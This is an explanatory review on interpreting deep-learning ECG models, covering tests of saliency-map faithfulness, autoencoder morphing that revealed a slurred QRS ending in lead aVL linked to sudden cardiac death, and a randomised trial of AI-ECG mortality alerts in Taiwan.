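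In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the T wave, where colour could refer to the QT interval, the height of the wave or its shape. They rank explanations from 0 (none) to 5 (an expert's account), and put these maps at level 1 because they show only location. A level 2 explanation would show how the forecast changes when a feature of the ECG changes. Researchers have tried to show this with artificial ECGs.

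More precise colouring would not solve this. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Local Inspection* that such a map gives each reading its own number, but a width or slope is a relationship between readings.

### Maps for a heart failure model

HF-ECGNet is an example of how researchers currently use these methods. Li and colleagues built it to predict whether heart failure patients will die in hospital or within 30 days of admission. The team used 104,844 ECGs from 16,757 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. On new patients, the network's AUC was 0.664 from the first ECG and 0.691 when the team averaged its scores over the first three days. A composite model that added age, sex, other illnesses and similar facts reached 0.725.

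Li and colleagues present three Grad-CAM maps. One highlights a run of fast heartbeats, another irregular stretches in a trace with sinus arrhythmia (a varying heart rate in which each beat still starts in the normal place), and the third early extra beats from the ventricles. The team takes this match with known high-risk patterns as preliminary evidence that the network has learned clinically relevant features.

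There are only three maps, all from ECGs that the network flagged correctly. With the three-day average, only 12.5% of flagged patients died, so seven out of eight flags were false alarms. Maps of those false alarms would have been a useful comparison. If they also highlighted fast or extra beats, the match would do little to explain why some patients died. Sinus arrhythmia is often harmless, so it's a doubtful example of a high-risk pattern.

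The team applied SHAP only to the composite model, which treats the ECG network's score as one of nine inputs. That score had the largest average influence, at 34.7%, so the composite model relies heavily on it, but the analysis doesn't show which part of the ECG produced the score.

Li and colleagues report no test of whether the Grad-CAM maps reflect what the network uses, and they acknowledge that its internal reasoning is still not directly accessible. Studies commonly omit such tests. *ECG-XPLAIM*, a paper on detecting abnormal rhythms, cites a review by Salih and colleagues in which 43% of cardiology studies did not assess the quality of their explanations.

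### Randomising the weights

A map is faithful if it correctly shows what the network's output depends on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a simple test of this on networks that classify images. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change.

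Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed almost the same. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in any picture without any training. An ECG method with this fault might highlight the QRS complex because it is the steepest part of the trace, whatever the network had learned.

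Arends and colleagues repeated the test with twelve methods on an ECG network for atrial fibrillation. All the maps soon lost most of their resemblance to the originals. Once every layer was random, most maps had almost no correlation with the originals, but those from gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the ECG) kept some. *LightX3ECG* (2022) ran a smaller check on 100 ECGs and randomised only the last layer. The new maps correlated only weakly with the originals (0.10 to 0.11 for a version of Grad-CAM and 0.16 to 0.18 for SHAP), so both methods passed.

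Passing this test proves little, however. A method that turned the weights into a pattern of random dots would also pass, because changing the weights would change the dots.

### Deleting the highlighted part

If a map marks what the network uses, altering those readings should disrupt its predictions. Arends and colleagues trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine ECG diagnoses, on about 870,000 ECGs. The networks' average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The researchers then replaced the most strongly highlighted readings with values estimated from neighbouring readings plus some noise, 1% at a time, until they had altered 30% of the trace.

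| Method that chose the readings | AUC after altering 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Gradient saliency | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The networks were still nearly as accurate after losing the 30% of readings that Grad-CAM had marked as most important. This is a poor result for Grad-CAM, the method that Li and colleagues used. However, the test may favour gradient methods, because they select the readings where a small change affects the score most, and adding noise to those readings is an efficient way to make a network less accurate.

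Comparing the result with random deletion also helps, because any damaged trace may confuse a network. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports this comparison for a model that classifies abnormal heart rhythms. Removing the 20% of features that the maps ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% when features were ranked at random. The maps therefore contained real information about the model.

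The two tests can give conflicting results. Grad-CAM did well when Arends and colleagues randomised the weights but worst when they altered the readings, while SmoothGrad did the opposite. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes a similar gap between randomisation checks and measures of faithfulness. Researchers who report only one test may have chosen, knowingly or not, the one their method passes.

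### Checking maps against a known answer

Wagner and colleagues compared four highlighting methods on networks trained to measure the height of a particular wave in each lead, a task where they knew what the map should show. For example, a good map for the height of the T wave in lead V1 should colour the T wave in V1. Only gradient saliency focused on the right part of the heartbeat, while the other three methods, including Grad-CAM, failed to do so.

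Gumpfer and colleagues checked the maps against medical guidelines. They trained four networks to recognise four heart conditions, then measured how much of each map's colour fell on the part of the heartbeat that cardiologists use for the diagnosis. For ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, that part is the low, nearly flat ST segment between the QRS complex and the T wave. For right bundle branch block, in which the electrical pulse reaches the right ventricle late, it is the tall QRS complex.

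| Method | Ischaemia: colour on the ST segment | Right bundle branch block: colour on the QRS |
|---|---|---|
| Random colouring | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Gradient | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP | 14.7% | 91.1% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 4.6% | 97.0% |
| LRP adjusted for signal height | 63.8% | 87.0% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's score back through the network and divides it among the ECG readings. For the same network and the same ECGs, the ordinary form of LRP put 4.6% of the colour on the ST segment, and the adjusted form put 63.8% there. A researcher who saw only one of these maps could have concluded that the network ignored the ST segment or that it relied on it, depending on which form produced the map.

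Much of the difference arises because several methods multiply the gradient by the voltage, or by its distance from a baseline. If the gradient is the same everywhere, a reading of 1 millivolt at the top of the QRS gets 20 times as much colour as a reading of 0.05 millivolts in the ST segment. The adjusted version uses only whether the voltage is positive or negative, so tall waves don't get extra colour for their height. Nine of the thirteen methods did worse than random colouring for at least one condition.

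These scores measure agreement with cardiologists, which Gumpfer and colleagues note is not the same as faithfulness. If a network had learned to detect ischaemia from something outside the ST segment, a map that faithfully showed this would score badly.

The way researchers draw the ECG can also affect the map. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two networks to detect a dangerous delay in the heart's recharging. One received plain drawings of single heartbeats, and the other received the same drawings with the area under the QT interval coloured in. With nearly all eight methods tested, the second network's maps were more stable and fell more on the QT interval. But a map that only followed the added colour would also fall there, so the better location is weak evidence that the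 map shows what the network relied on.

### The same network, trained again

Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each diagnosis on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods, though it was 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Even for normal rhythm, where one would expect few relevant features, the average across methods was 0.57.

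The maps may differ because the highlighting methods are unreliable or because the networks use different features. One network might identify atrial fibrillation from the missing P waves and another from the uneven spacing of the beats, so even faithful maps of the two would differ. In either case, a map of one network is poor evidence of a general sign of disease. A research team looking for a new marker should at least check that it appears again after retraining.

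*From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) notes that the data came from a single hospital and that the networks shared one design, so the maps might be more stable at other hospitals or with other designs. None of the tests described here used a network that predicts death. Such networks probably combine many weak signs, which could make their maps harder to get right.

### Grouping the network's internal signals

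*Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* (Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives moments in an ECG the same colour if the network processed them in a similar way. For each moment, the method collects the outputs of the network's last three blocks of layers into a list of numbers. A clustering program then sorts the moments into 20 groups with similar lists, and each group gets its own colour.

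In a network trained on ECG diagnoses, many groups corresponded to specific parts of the heartbeat, although nobody had labelled those parts. Three groups covered the start, peak and end of the T wave. The groups also differed between diagnoses.

The team tested how much of the network's information the groups kept by training a simple model only on the share of each ECG that fell into each group. Its answers matched the network's 93% of the time, compared with 79% for a similar model trained on the raw voltages. The groups therefore preserve much of what the network uses, but they don't show how much each group contributed to a particular answer.

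Boubekki and colleagues also applied the method to a network that estimates age. For a 35-year-old whose age the network estimated as 57, the end of the QRS complex fell into a group more common in people with older predicted ages. This is more specific than colouring the QRS complex, because it links one part of the beat to an overestimate. But a cardiologist still has to work out what the beats in that group have in common. The team did not test the method on a mortality model, although three of the five had also worked on AIRE.

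### Faithful, sensible or causal

Suppose a map for a mortality model highlights the spikes that a pacemaker leaves on the trace. The map may be faithful, meaning that the score depends on the spikes, and it may make sense to a cardiologist, who knows that people with pacemakers have heart disease. But the spikes do not cause death, and switching off the pacemaker to remove them could kill the patient.

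Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Gradient saliency has the firmest basis for faithfulness because it gives the exact effect of a tiny change in each voltage, though not of a large one. SHAP can reliably divide a forecast among a model's inputs when they are few and named, as in HF-ECGNet's composite model, but its approximations for raw voltages did less well in the tests. Grad-CAM has the weakest support on ECGs. Time-localised clusters describe the network's internal signals rather than its reasons for a forecast.

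Cardiologists can judge whether any method's map makes sense, but only if they know where the sign should be. Guidelines specify where to look for ischaemia. No comparable rule specifies which part of the trace should predict death from any cause, so a strange map could be an error, a shortcut or a discovery. Maps are hardest to check for outcomes that doctors don't traditionally read from an ECG, such as mortality risk. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review, describes interpretability as particularly important for these outcomes.

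These methods describe only the network's calculation, so they cannot show that a feature causes death. That would take evidence from patients, such as a trial of a treatment that narrows the QRS.

### What maps are good for

Wagner and colleagues defend maps as a tool for developers, and don't claim that a single map helps a doctor with a single patient. They average maps over many patients with the same diagnosis, so that oddities of one trace matter less. They also test directly whether a network uses a particular named feature. They collect ECGs with and without the feature, find how the network's internal signals differ between the two groups, and check whether shifting the signals in that direction changes the forecast. The networks consistently used the cardiologists' criteria for all the conditions they studied.

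This can show whether the model uses the width or the height of the QRS complex, which colouring the complex does not show. But it works only for features that already have a name.

A developer can also use a map without trusting it fully. If it colours the blank margin of an ECG image or the spikes of a pacemaker, the developer can retrain the model without that feature to test whether it matters. The test wastes some computing time if the map is misleading, but it may expose a fault that nobody had thought of. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* used Grad-CAM partly to check for such spurious features. Boubekki and colleagues cite skin cancer models that relied on irrelevant features of the images. Their own method also exposed errors in the data, including an ECG labelled normal that showed signs of an old heart attack.

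A map that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the trace. For example, a recorder's filter or a conversion between sampling rates alters the whole trace, including the QRS complex. A network that relied on such a difference could produce a map that highlights the QRS complex, which a cardiologist would probably find reassuring.

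## Can artificial ECGs reveal what a model has learned?

A saliency map can highlight the QRS complex without showing whether its width, height or shape affects the score. One way to find out is to take a real ECG that the model rates as low-risk, alter it in small steps until the model rates it as high-risk, and compare the two traces. A cardiologist can then look for the same difference in other patients.

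Keeping the altered trace realistic is difficult. A program that changed the voltages directly could raise the score through thousands of changes that a heart wouldn't produce, each too small for a cardiologist to notice. Researchers therefore use a generative model, a network that produces realistic artificial traces, to restrict the changes to ones that look like real heartbeats.

### Compressing a heartbeat

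The usual generative model for this purpose is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a heartbeat into a list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder turns the code back into a heartbeat. At 75 beats a minute and 500 readings a second, one beat in twelve leads consists of 4,800 voltages. The code is much shorter, so the networks can rebuild the beat well only if they learn what heartbeats have in common. Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder*, used a code of 25 numbers for each heartbeat and still got natural-looking artificial beats.

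For each number in the code, the encoder gives a centre μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random value from that range. Training lowers this penalty:

penalty = rebuilding error + β × sum of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number with a centre of 0 and a spread of 1 adds nothing to the sum. Moving the centre to 2 adds 2, and shrinking the spread to 0.1 adds about 1.8. The encoder therefore keeps the codes of different beats close together and slightly blurred, and the decoder learns to draw a plausible beat from almost any code in that region, including codes that belong to no real patient. The constant β sets the weight of this sum relative to accurate rebuilding.

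Once the autoencoder is trained, researchers can change one number at a time and see how the beat changes. Changing one number might widen the QRS complex, and changing another might flatten the T wave. Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues compressed the ECGs of 41,927 UK Biobank participants into 32 numbers each (*Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, 2025). The numbers correlated with standard measurements and were strongly associated with features of the heart on MRI scans, although the autoencoder had been trained only to rebuild ECGs.

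### Forecasting from the code

FactorECG, an earlier system from Utrecht, uses the code to make forecasts. A simple model takes the code's numbers as inputs, so a doctor can see which ones raised a patient's risk and how each one changes the shape of the beat. In *A Novel Variational Autoencoder Framework for Explainable AI‐ECG*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues propose a similar approach, based on more than 3 million ECGs, because they consider explanations added after training ambiguous and inconsistent. But a forecast made from the code can't use anything the encoder discarded.

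Patlatzoglou and several co-authors belong to the Imperial College London group behind AIRE, the model that forecasts survival from a single ECG. The group also uses autoencoders to explain networks that read the trace directly. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes the autoencoder it trained for AIRE-DM, a sister model that forecasts diabetes. The training data were median beats, which show the typical shape of a patient's heartbeat over a whole recording.

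Sau and colleagues also found that AIRE's score was associated with the structure and function of the heart, and with genes related to heart structure, biological ageing and metabolic syndrome (a cluster of conditions such as obesity and high blood pressure). They conclude that AIRE is "explainable" and "biologically plausible".

The AIRE-DM paper describes how the group runs this kind of search. The researchers first subtract the part of the score that age and sex predict, then test the rest against 1,452 traits in the UK Biobank. At the usual threshold of 1 in 20, about 73 traits would appear linked to the score by chance, so the team divides the threshold by the number of tests to get about 1 in 29,000.

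Such results make it less likely that a score reflects only hospital artefacts. The genetic links are particularly useful because neither the ward nor the ECG machine can change a patient's genes. "Plausible" seems fair, but these associations don't justify "explainable". Any score that predicts death will be associated with many things that shorten life, and a list of those things doesn't show which part of the trace produced the score. A gene could even affect the score through body weight, because a larger chest changes the voltages that reach the electrodes.

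### Morphing a low-risk beat

The most detailed attempt to turn a network's forecast into a visible sign comes from Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*. They combined an autoencoder with a second network that scores the risk of sudden cardiac death, an unexpected death from a heart that stops pumping. They call the procedure morphing:

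1. The encoder turns a real patient's low-risk beat into a code of 512 numbers.
2. A program calculates how the predicted risk would respond to a small change in each number.
3. It moves every number slightly in the direction that raises the risk.
4. The decoder draws the new beat, the second network scores it, and the program returns to step 2.

The third step follows a simple rule:

new code = old code + step size × slope of the risk

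Suppose a code has only two numbers, 0.50 and −1.00, and the risk has slopes of 3 and −1. With a step size of 0.01, the new code is 0.53 and −1.01. The program repeated this step up to 2,000 times, stopping early if the artificial beat scored higher than 90% of beats. Each beat took hours, so the team did this for 56 chosen at random.

Each series starts from one patient's beat, so the comparison excludes most of the differences between patients that are unrelated to risk. But a morph is only worth studying if the network guiding it predicts well.

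### Forecasting sudden cardiac death

An implanted defibrillator can detect a dangerous heart rhythm and end it with a shock. Doctors choose patients for one mainly by LVEF, an ultrasound measure of how well the heart pumps. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that LVEF misses most people who die suddenly, and that two-thirds of defibrillators implanted because of a low LVEF never deliver a life-saving shock.

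The team obtained all 441,614 ECGs recorded from 2010 to 2016 in the Swedish region of Halland and linked them to death certificates. They counted a death as sudden if the certificate gave a cardiac or ill-defined cause and the patient died outside hospital or within 24 hours of admission. The network learned to predict sudden deaths within a year, to distinguish them from other deaths, and to recognise a low LVEF.

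Before any analysis, the team set aside a random 40% of patients in a "lockbox". They developed the model on the other 60% and submitted the paper with results from those patients. They retrained the network on the full 60%, froze it and opened the lockbox only after Nature had provisionally accepted the paper. This is unusually good protection against adjusting a model, even unintentionally, until it does well on the test data.

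The main test covered 113,072 ECGs from 35,417 lockbox patients who were under 80 and had no defibrillator. The AUC was 0.872. A standard ten-year risk score for cardiovascular disease reached 0.697 and the ECG model SEER reached 0.655, but neither was designed to predict sudden death within a year.

The team labelled 2.2% of the ECGs high-risk, and 7.0% of these preceded a sudden cardiac death within a year. An LVEF of 35% or less picked out 1.9% of the ECGs, with a rate of 4.6%. The two groups hardly overlapped:

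| Group | Share of ECGs | Sudden cardiac death within a year |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk ECG and low LVEF | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| High-risk ECG only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Low LVEF only | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Neither | 96.2% | about 0.4% |

The shares and the rate in the last row can be calculated from the paper's other figures. Doctors had not identified a low LVEF in 86.1% of the high-risk group, partly because they had measured LVEF for only 22.5% of the whole sample. A better comparison is among patients whose LVEF was measured and normal. The network's high-risk group among these patients also had a rate of 6.4%, so the network was identifying risk that the ultrasound had missed.

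These rates are less certain than you might expect from such a large dataset, because only 143 patients in the lockbox died suddenly within a year of an ECG, including some with defibrillators. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.0% rate is 4.9% to 9.5%. The team chose the largest group whose lower limit exceeded 4.9%, the typical rate among untreated patients in defibrillator trials. They seem to have applied that rule to the lockbox results, and if so, the 7.0% may be slightly too high. Only about a quarter of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death were in the high-risk group.

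### Tests in San Diego and Taipei

The team next applied the network, without retraining, to 251,858 ECGs from Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. They had no causes of death for these patients, so they tested whether the network could forecast a diagnosis of ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, the dangerous rhythms that a defibrillator treats. Its AUC was 0.822, compared with 0.717 for the same diagnoses in Sweden. Among the riskiest 2.2% of the American ECGs, 29.1% were followed by such a diagnosis within a year, compared with 3.8% overall.

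Models don't usually perform better outside the country where they were developed, as this one did. At the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely as Swedish ones to have one of these rhythms on record. The team suggests that American hospitals look harder for these rhythms because they are paid more for finding them, so fewer correct predictions would be counted as wrong. The team also found that predicted risks varied more among the American patients, which makes it easier to rank them by risk. The San Diego recordings came from a GE system and the Swedish ones from a Philips system, so the network can't have relied entirely on a quirk of one manufacturer's equipment.

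The team used a registry from National Taiwan University Hospital in Taipei that included 257 emergency patients whose hearts had stopped and 4,011 other emergency patients for comparison. Research staff had investigated each case and attributed 96 of the arrests to an abnormal rhythm. Using earlier ECGs, typically from about a year before, the network separated these 96 patients from the comparison group with an AUC of 0.767.

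For the other arrests, which had causes such as lung or brain disease, the AUC was only 0.582. A network that had only learned to recognise old or frail people should have done better. However, the comparison patients were ill enough to visit an emergency department, so a general measure of illness would have had more difficulty telling the two groups apart.

### Most deaths in the high-risk group were not sudden

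The Swedish results for deaths from all causes make the network look less specific to sudden death. The team fitted a formula that adds up the effects of a high-risk ECG and a defibrillator, adjusted for age and sex. It estimates that about 36% of high-risk patients without a defibrillator would die of any cause within a year, but only about 7% would die suddenly. Roughly four in five deaths in this group would therefore not be sudden, and a defibrillator might not prevent them.

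The same formula can suggest whether defibrillators help. It predicts a 6.65% rate of sudden death for patients with both a high-risk ECG and a defibrillator, by considering each factor separately. Their actual rate was 3.62 percentage points lower, a reduction of 54.4%. For patients with a low LVEF, the reduction was 67.5%, similar to what randomised trials have found, which is a useful check on the method.

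Deaths from all causes were 12.6 points lower than predicted in high-risk patients with defibrillators. Obermeyer and colleagues see this as further evidence that the deaths were preventable. But something other than the defibrillators could explain part of the difference, because defibrillators can prevent only deaths from abnormal rhythms, and sudden deaths fell by less than 4 points. Some sudden deaths may have been recorded as something else on death certificates, but doctors may also have given defibrillators to patients who were healthier in other ways. The team acknowledges this risk of confounding and says a randomised trial will be crucial.

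### The slur in lead aVL

When the team morphed low-risk beats into high-risk ones, most of the visible changes were familiar to cardiologists. The heart's average electrical direction rotated to the left, which made the QRS complex taller in leads I and aVL and smaller in lead III. Cardiologists call this left axis deviation, and it can mean that one of the fine branches that carry the electrical pulse through the left ventricle is blocked. The chest leads also showed a pattern associated with poor blood supply to the heart.

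One change was new, as far as the team could tell. In the low-risk version of lead aVL, which views the heart from the left shoulder, the trace dropped steeply from the peak of the QRS complex, dipped below the baseline and came back up. In the high-risk version, it sloped down more gradually without the sharp dip, an ending the team calls "slurred".

To measure the slur in real ECGs, the researchers calculated how much the voltage changes from one reading to the next between the peak and the end of the QRS complex, and how abruptly those changes vary. For example, if a sharp ending has the readings 10, 4, −3, 0 and a slurred one has 10, 7, 3, 0, the changes are −6, −7, +3 in the sharp ending and −3, −4, −3 in the slurred one.

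| | Sharp ending | Slurred ending |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between readings | −6, −7, 3 | −3, −4, −3 |
| Average size of the changes | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Average difference between successive changes | 5.5 | 1 |

Low values on both measures indicate a slur. In the Swedish and American data, lower values were associated with significantly higher risk. In Taiwan, the association was similar in size but not statistically significant, probably because there were fewer patients.

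The slur predicted sudden death even when the team put it in the same regression as left axis deviation, heart rate, QRS width and other standard measurements. Its effect was about as large as that of left axis deviation. The team included left axis deviation because rotating the heart's electrical direction also changes the shape of aVL, so the slur might have been a by-product of that rotation.

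The study's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the team's replies, gives figures for an earlier version of the model. On the first measure, a one-standard-deviation increase in slurring was associated with an extra 0.10 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.08 for left axis deviation. The overall risk was about 0.5%, so neither effect is trivial. On the second measure, the extra risk of sudden death was only 0.03 points, which was not significant.

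### How much of the model does the slur explain?

One referee found it surprising that a change in a single lead should matter so much, and asked how well aVL would do alone. The team trained twelve new networks, one for each lead, and also tested the two slur measurements without any network. These results, again for the earlier version, come from the *Peer Review File*:

| Information used | AUC | Sudden cardiac death in the riskiest 1.8% |
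|---|---|---|
| Slur in aVL, first measure | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Slur in aVL, second measure | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Whole trace in aVL | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| All twelve leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |

The single-lead networks had AUCs from 0.78 to 0.82, so aVL did not stand out. Even the slur measurements worked about as well in most other leads as in aVL, and in lead III they reached 0.61 and 0.63. The team replied that predictive power is spread across the leads, while the sign people can see is concentrated in aVL. They suggest that the network is detecting a process that affects the whole heart muscle.

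Part of the overlap also comes from arithmetic. The machine calculates aVL as lead I minus half of lead II, so aVL can't contain any information that those two leads lack.

Either measurement of the slur in aVL gives about a quarter of the full network's advantage over guessing. A cardiologist who used only the slur to pick which of two patients would die suddenly would be right about 58% of the time. That is within the range of first-round scores in Geisinger's 401-pair survey, although that survey used different pairs and a different outcome.

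The team describes the measurements as simple proxies for the shape, and a better measurement might capture more. They say they chose the slur to suggest hypotheses about the heart, not for its predictive power. That is a reasonable aim, but the slur leaves most of the network's accuracy unexplained. Left axis deviation and the other familiar changes presumably explain some of the rest.

The regressions test whether the slur predicts death, so they also don't show how much the network relies on it. The slur could account for a quarter of the advantage even if the network's score depended on something else that usually accompanies it. A more direct test would be to sharpen only the end of the QRS complex in real high-risk ECGs and measure how far their scores fell.

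### A possible cause

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the slur comes from fibrosis, in which collagen builds up between the heart's muscle cells. Collagen doesn't conduct electricity, so if small patches were scattered through the muscle, the electrical pulse would have to keep splitting to get around them and would become more disorganised as it spread. The effect would be greatest at the end of the QRS complex, when the pulse reaches the last parts of the ventricles. Fibrosis is already known to disturb heart rhythms, and it could also explain the left axis deviation, because the branch involved is thin and easily damaged.

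The team had MRI scans for a small number of patients. A reviewer who did not know the patients' scores found subtle, widespread signs of possible fibrosis significantly more often in the riskiest 10%. But these patients' doctors had some reason to order a scan, and MRI often misses this type of fibrosis. Only a biopsy can confirm it. The team has not yet compared ECGs with biopsies and calls the findings speculative.

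Even if biopsies confirmed that patients with the slur have more fibrosis, this would not prove that fibrosis kills them. Years of high blood pressure, for instance, could cause both the fibrosis and the deaths. But researchers now have a specific idea to test, which they could not have gotten from a risk score alone.

### What the artificial beats can miss

Some of the changes in a morph may come from the decoder that draws it rather than from the network under study. If left axis deviation and the slur often occur together in real patients, the decoder will tend to produce both, even if the score responds to only one. *MiMICRI*, a framework for explaining models that read heart scans, requires an altered example to be plausible and to change as little as possible. The Swedish morphs look plausible, but they change several features at once.

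Autoencoders also rebuild ECGs imperfectly. A fairly simple one in *Dynamic prediction of malignant ventricular arrhythmias using neural networks* produced average beats that correlated with the originals at 0.93. Autoencoders tend to smooth out fine detail, which is a particular concern here because a slur is a smoother version of a sharp dip. Obermeyer and colleagues addressed this well with two checks on real ECGs. They found the same differences between low-risk and high-risk beats, and the slur predicted risk when they measured it. Any new sign from a generative model should have to pass both checks.

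The autoencoder drew single beats, so the morphs also could not show a fast heart rate, an irregular rhythm or an occasional extra beat. To guide the morphing, the team had to retrain the predictor on single beats, using the original training data, before they opened the lockbox. The retrained network is closely related to the one that reached 0.872, but it may rely on different features.

Geisinger's network differs even more, because it forecasts death from any cause. The Swedish network was trained specifically to separate sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths, so its most useful features may help little in forecasting a death from cancer or sepsis. Researchers could also morph beats with a mortality model, but the result would probably be a mixture of signs that is harder to interpret. A 2026 review, *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*,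 describes the clinical use of artificial ECGs as at an early stage and in need of rigorous validation.

### Not ready to guide treatment

Sumeet Chugh, who heads a centre for preventing cardiac arrest at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center and took no part in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators (*AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*). In the same article, Obermeyer said he would not suggest that anyone get a defibrillator because of a high-risk ECG alone, but proposed using the score to decide who should have further tests. Patient Care Online (2026) told primary care clinicians that the findings were "not yet practice-changing".

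According to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026), clinicians will next offer people with high-risk ECGs further testing with a patch that monitors the heart continuously. If the patch records a dangerous rhythm, the doctor will have evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the network.

Other researchers can't yet run the network. A referee objected that the team had not released the network's weights, and the team replied that it was unsure how European privacy law would apply to them. The slur is easier to check, because any hospital with stored ECGs and records of sudden deaths can calculate the two measurements and see whether they predict those deaths.

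## Do patients live longer when doctors are given the forecast?

An accurate forecast may not help patients, because their doctors may already know who is most at risk, ignore the score, or have no treatment to offer. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give doctors the forecast for a randomly chosen group of patients, withhold it for the rest, and compare deaths between the two groups. A team in Taiwan ran this kind of trial with an ECG mortality model and published it in Nature Medicine in 2024 as *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*.

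### The Taiwanese trial

The team recruited 39 doctors in emergency and internal medicine, who treated 15,965 adults with an average age of 61. Each patient was having an ECG anyway. The team randomly assigned 8,001 patients to a group whose doctors would receive alerts and 7,964 to a control group, according to the copy of the trial's registry record on Syfrah (2021). Enrolment began in December 2021 and lasted about five months.

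If an ECG in the alert group scored above the 95th percentile, the patient's doctor got a text message within minutes. It contained a warning of a high risk of death, a request to "intensively attend to patient's conditions", and a link to the ECG and the model's prediction, but no reason for the score and no recommended treatment. Doctors got no messages about lower scores in the alert group, but could look them up in the patients' records.

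The 95th-percentile cutoff came from earlier research on a broader population. Patients in emergency departments and on wards are sicker than that population, so about 10% of the trial's patients scored above the cutoff, rather than 5%. The team also had scores for the control group, whose doctors didn't see the scores, so it could compare high-risk patients with and without alerts.

| Within 90 days | Alerts | No alerts | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
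|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Deaths, high-risk ECG | about 16% | about 23% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) |
| Cardiac deaths, high-risk ECG | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56) |

The percentages in the second row are estimates based on the hazard ratio and a figure from the cardiologist Eric Topol, who wrote in his newsletter that the alerts saved 7 lives per 100 high-risk patients.

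### How many patients per death avoided?

Across all patients, the death rate was 0.7 percentage points lower in the alert group, so doctors avoided one death for about every 143 patients in that group. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, they avoided one for every 14.

The overall reduction in deaths is largely among patients with high-risk ECGs. Of 1,000 patients, about 100 have high-risk ECGs, and 7 fewer of those 100 die, which accounts for the whole difference of 7 per 1,000. We would expect this pattern if the alerts were responsible, because only high-risk patients' doctors received them.

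The figure of 143 is very uncertain. If the true hazard ratio were 0.70, the lower end of the interval, the alerts would avoid one death for every 78 patients. At 0.99, they would avoid one for about every 2,300.

The trial also counted deaths only up to 90 days, so a death delayed from day 80 to day 100 counts as a death avoided. The result shows that more patients were alive after three months, but not how much longer they lived. The registered outcomes did not include quality of life, which matters to a patient who spends those extra weeks in intensive care.

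### Could the result be wrong?

The first concern is that the difference could be due to chance. The percentages work out to about 288 deaths in the alert group and 342 in the control group. Fewer than ten more deaths in the alert group would have pushed the top of the confidence interval past 1. If the alerts had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up in 3 or 4 of every 100 such trials. Results that only just reach statistical significance also tend to exaggerate the effect, because the same trial with slightly worse luck would have found no clear difference.

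The cardiac result looks far more impressive but rests on very few deaths. The percentages correspond to roughly 2 cardiac deaths with alerts and 19 without, in groups of about 800 high-risk patients each. Deciding whether a death was cardiac also takes judgement, and the registry record lists only the patients as blinded, so the people who assigned the causes may have known which group a patient was in. That could exaggerate the effect on cardiac deaths, but it couldn't affect the count of deaths from all causes. In *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, Merschel quotes Chin Lin, who led the study, calling the results "shocking". A reduction of more than 90% in cardiac deaths should probably be treated as an overestimate due to chance until another trial finds something similar.

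The same doctors treated both groups, which could have hidden part of the effect. A doctor who gets several alerts about patients with a fast heartbeat and a slight fever may start to watch similar patients in the control group more closely. The control group's death rate would then fall too, narrowing the gap between the groups.

Sharing doctors and wards could also have widened the gap between the groups, because a hospital has a limited number of intensive care beds. Suppose alerts save five patients in the alert group, but two patients in the control group die because alert patients are in the beds they needed. The trial would show a difference of seven deaths, although the alerts saved only three lives overall. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid both problems, but it would require many more hospitals and doctors.

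The doctors also knew when they had received an alert. This may have made them respond more strongly than they would outside a trial, though it doesn't make the count of deaths less reliable. According to Lin, the team asked them to take the alerts seriously. Each doctor also received only about one alert a week, since there were 800 high-risk patients among 39 doctors over five months. Doctors might pay less attention after three years, or if they were also getting alerts from several other systems. The effect in ordinary use could therefore be smaller.

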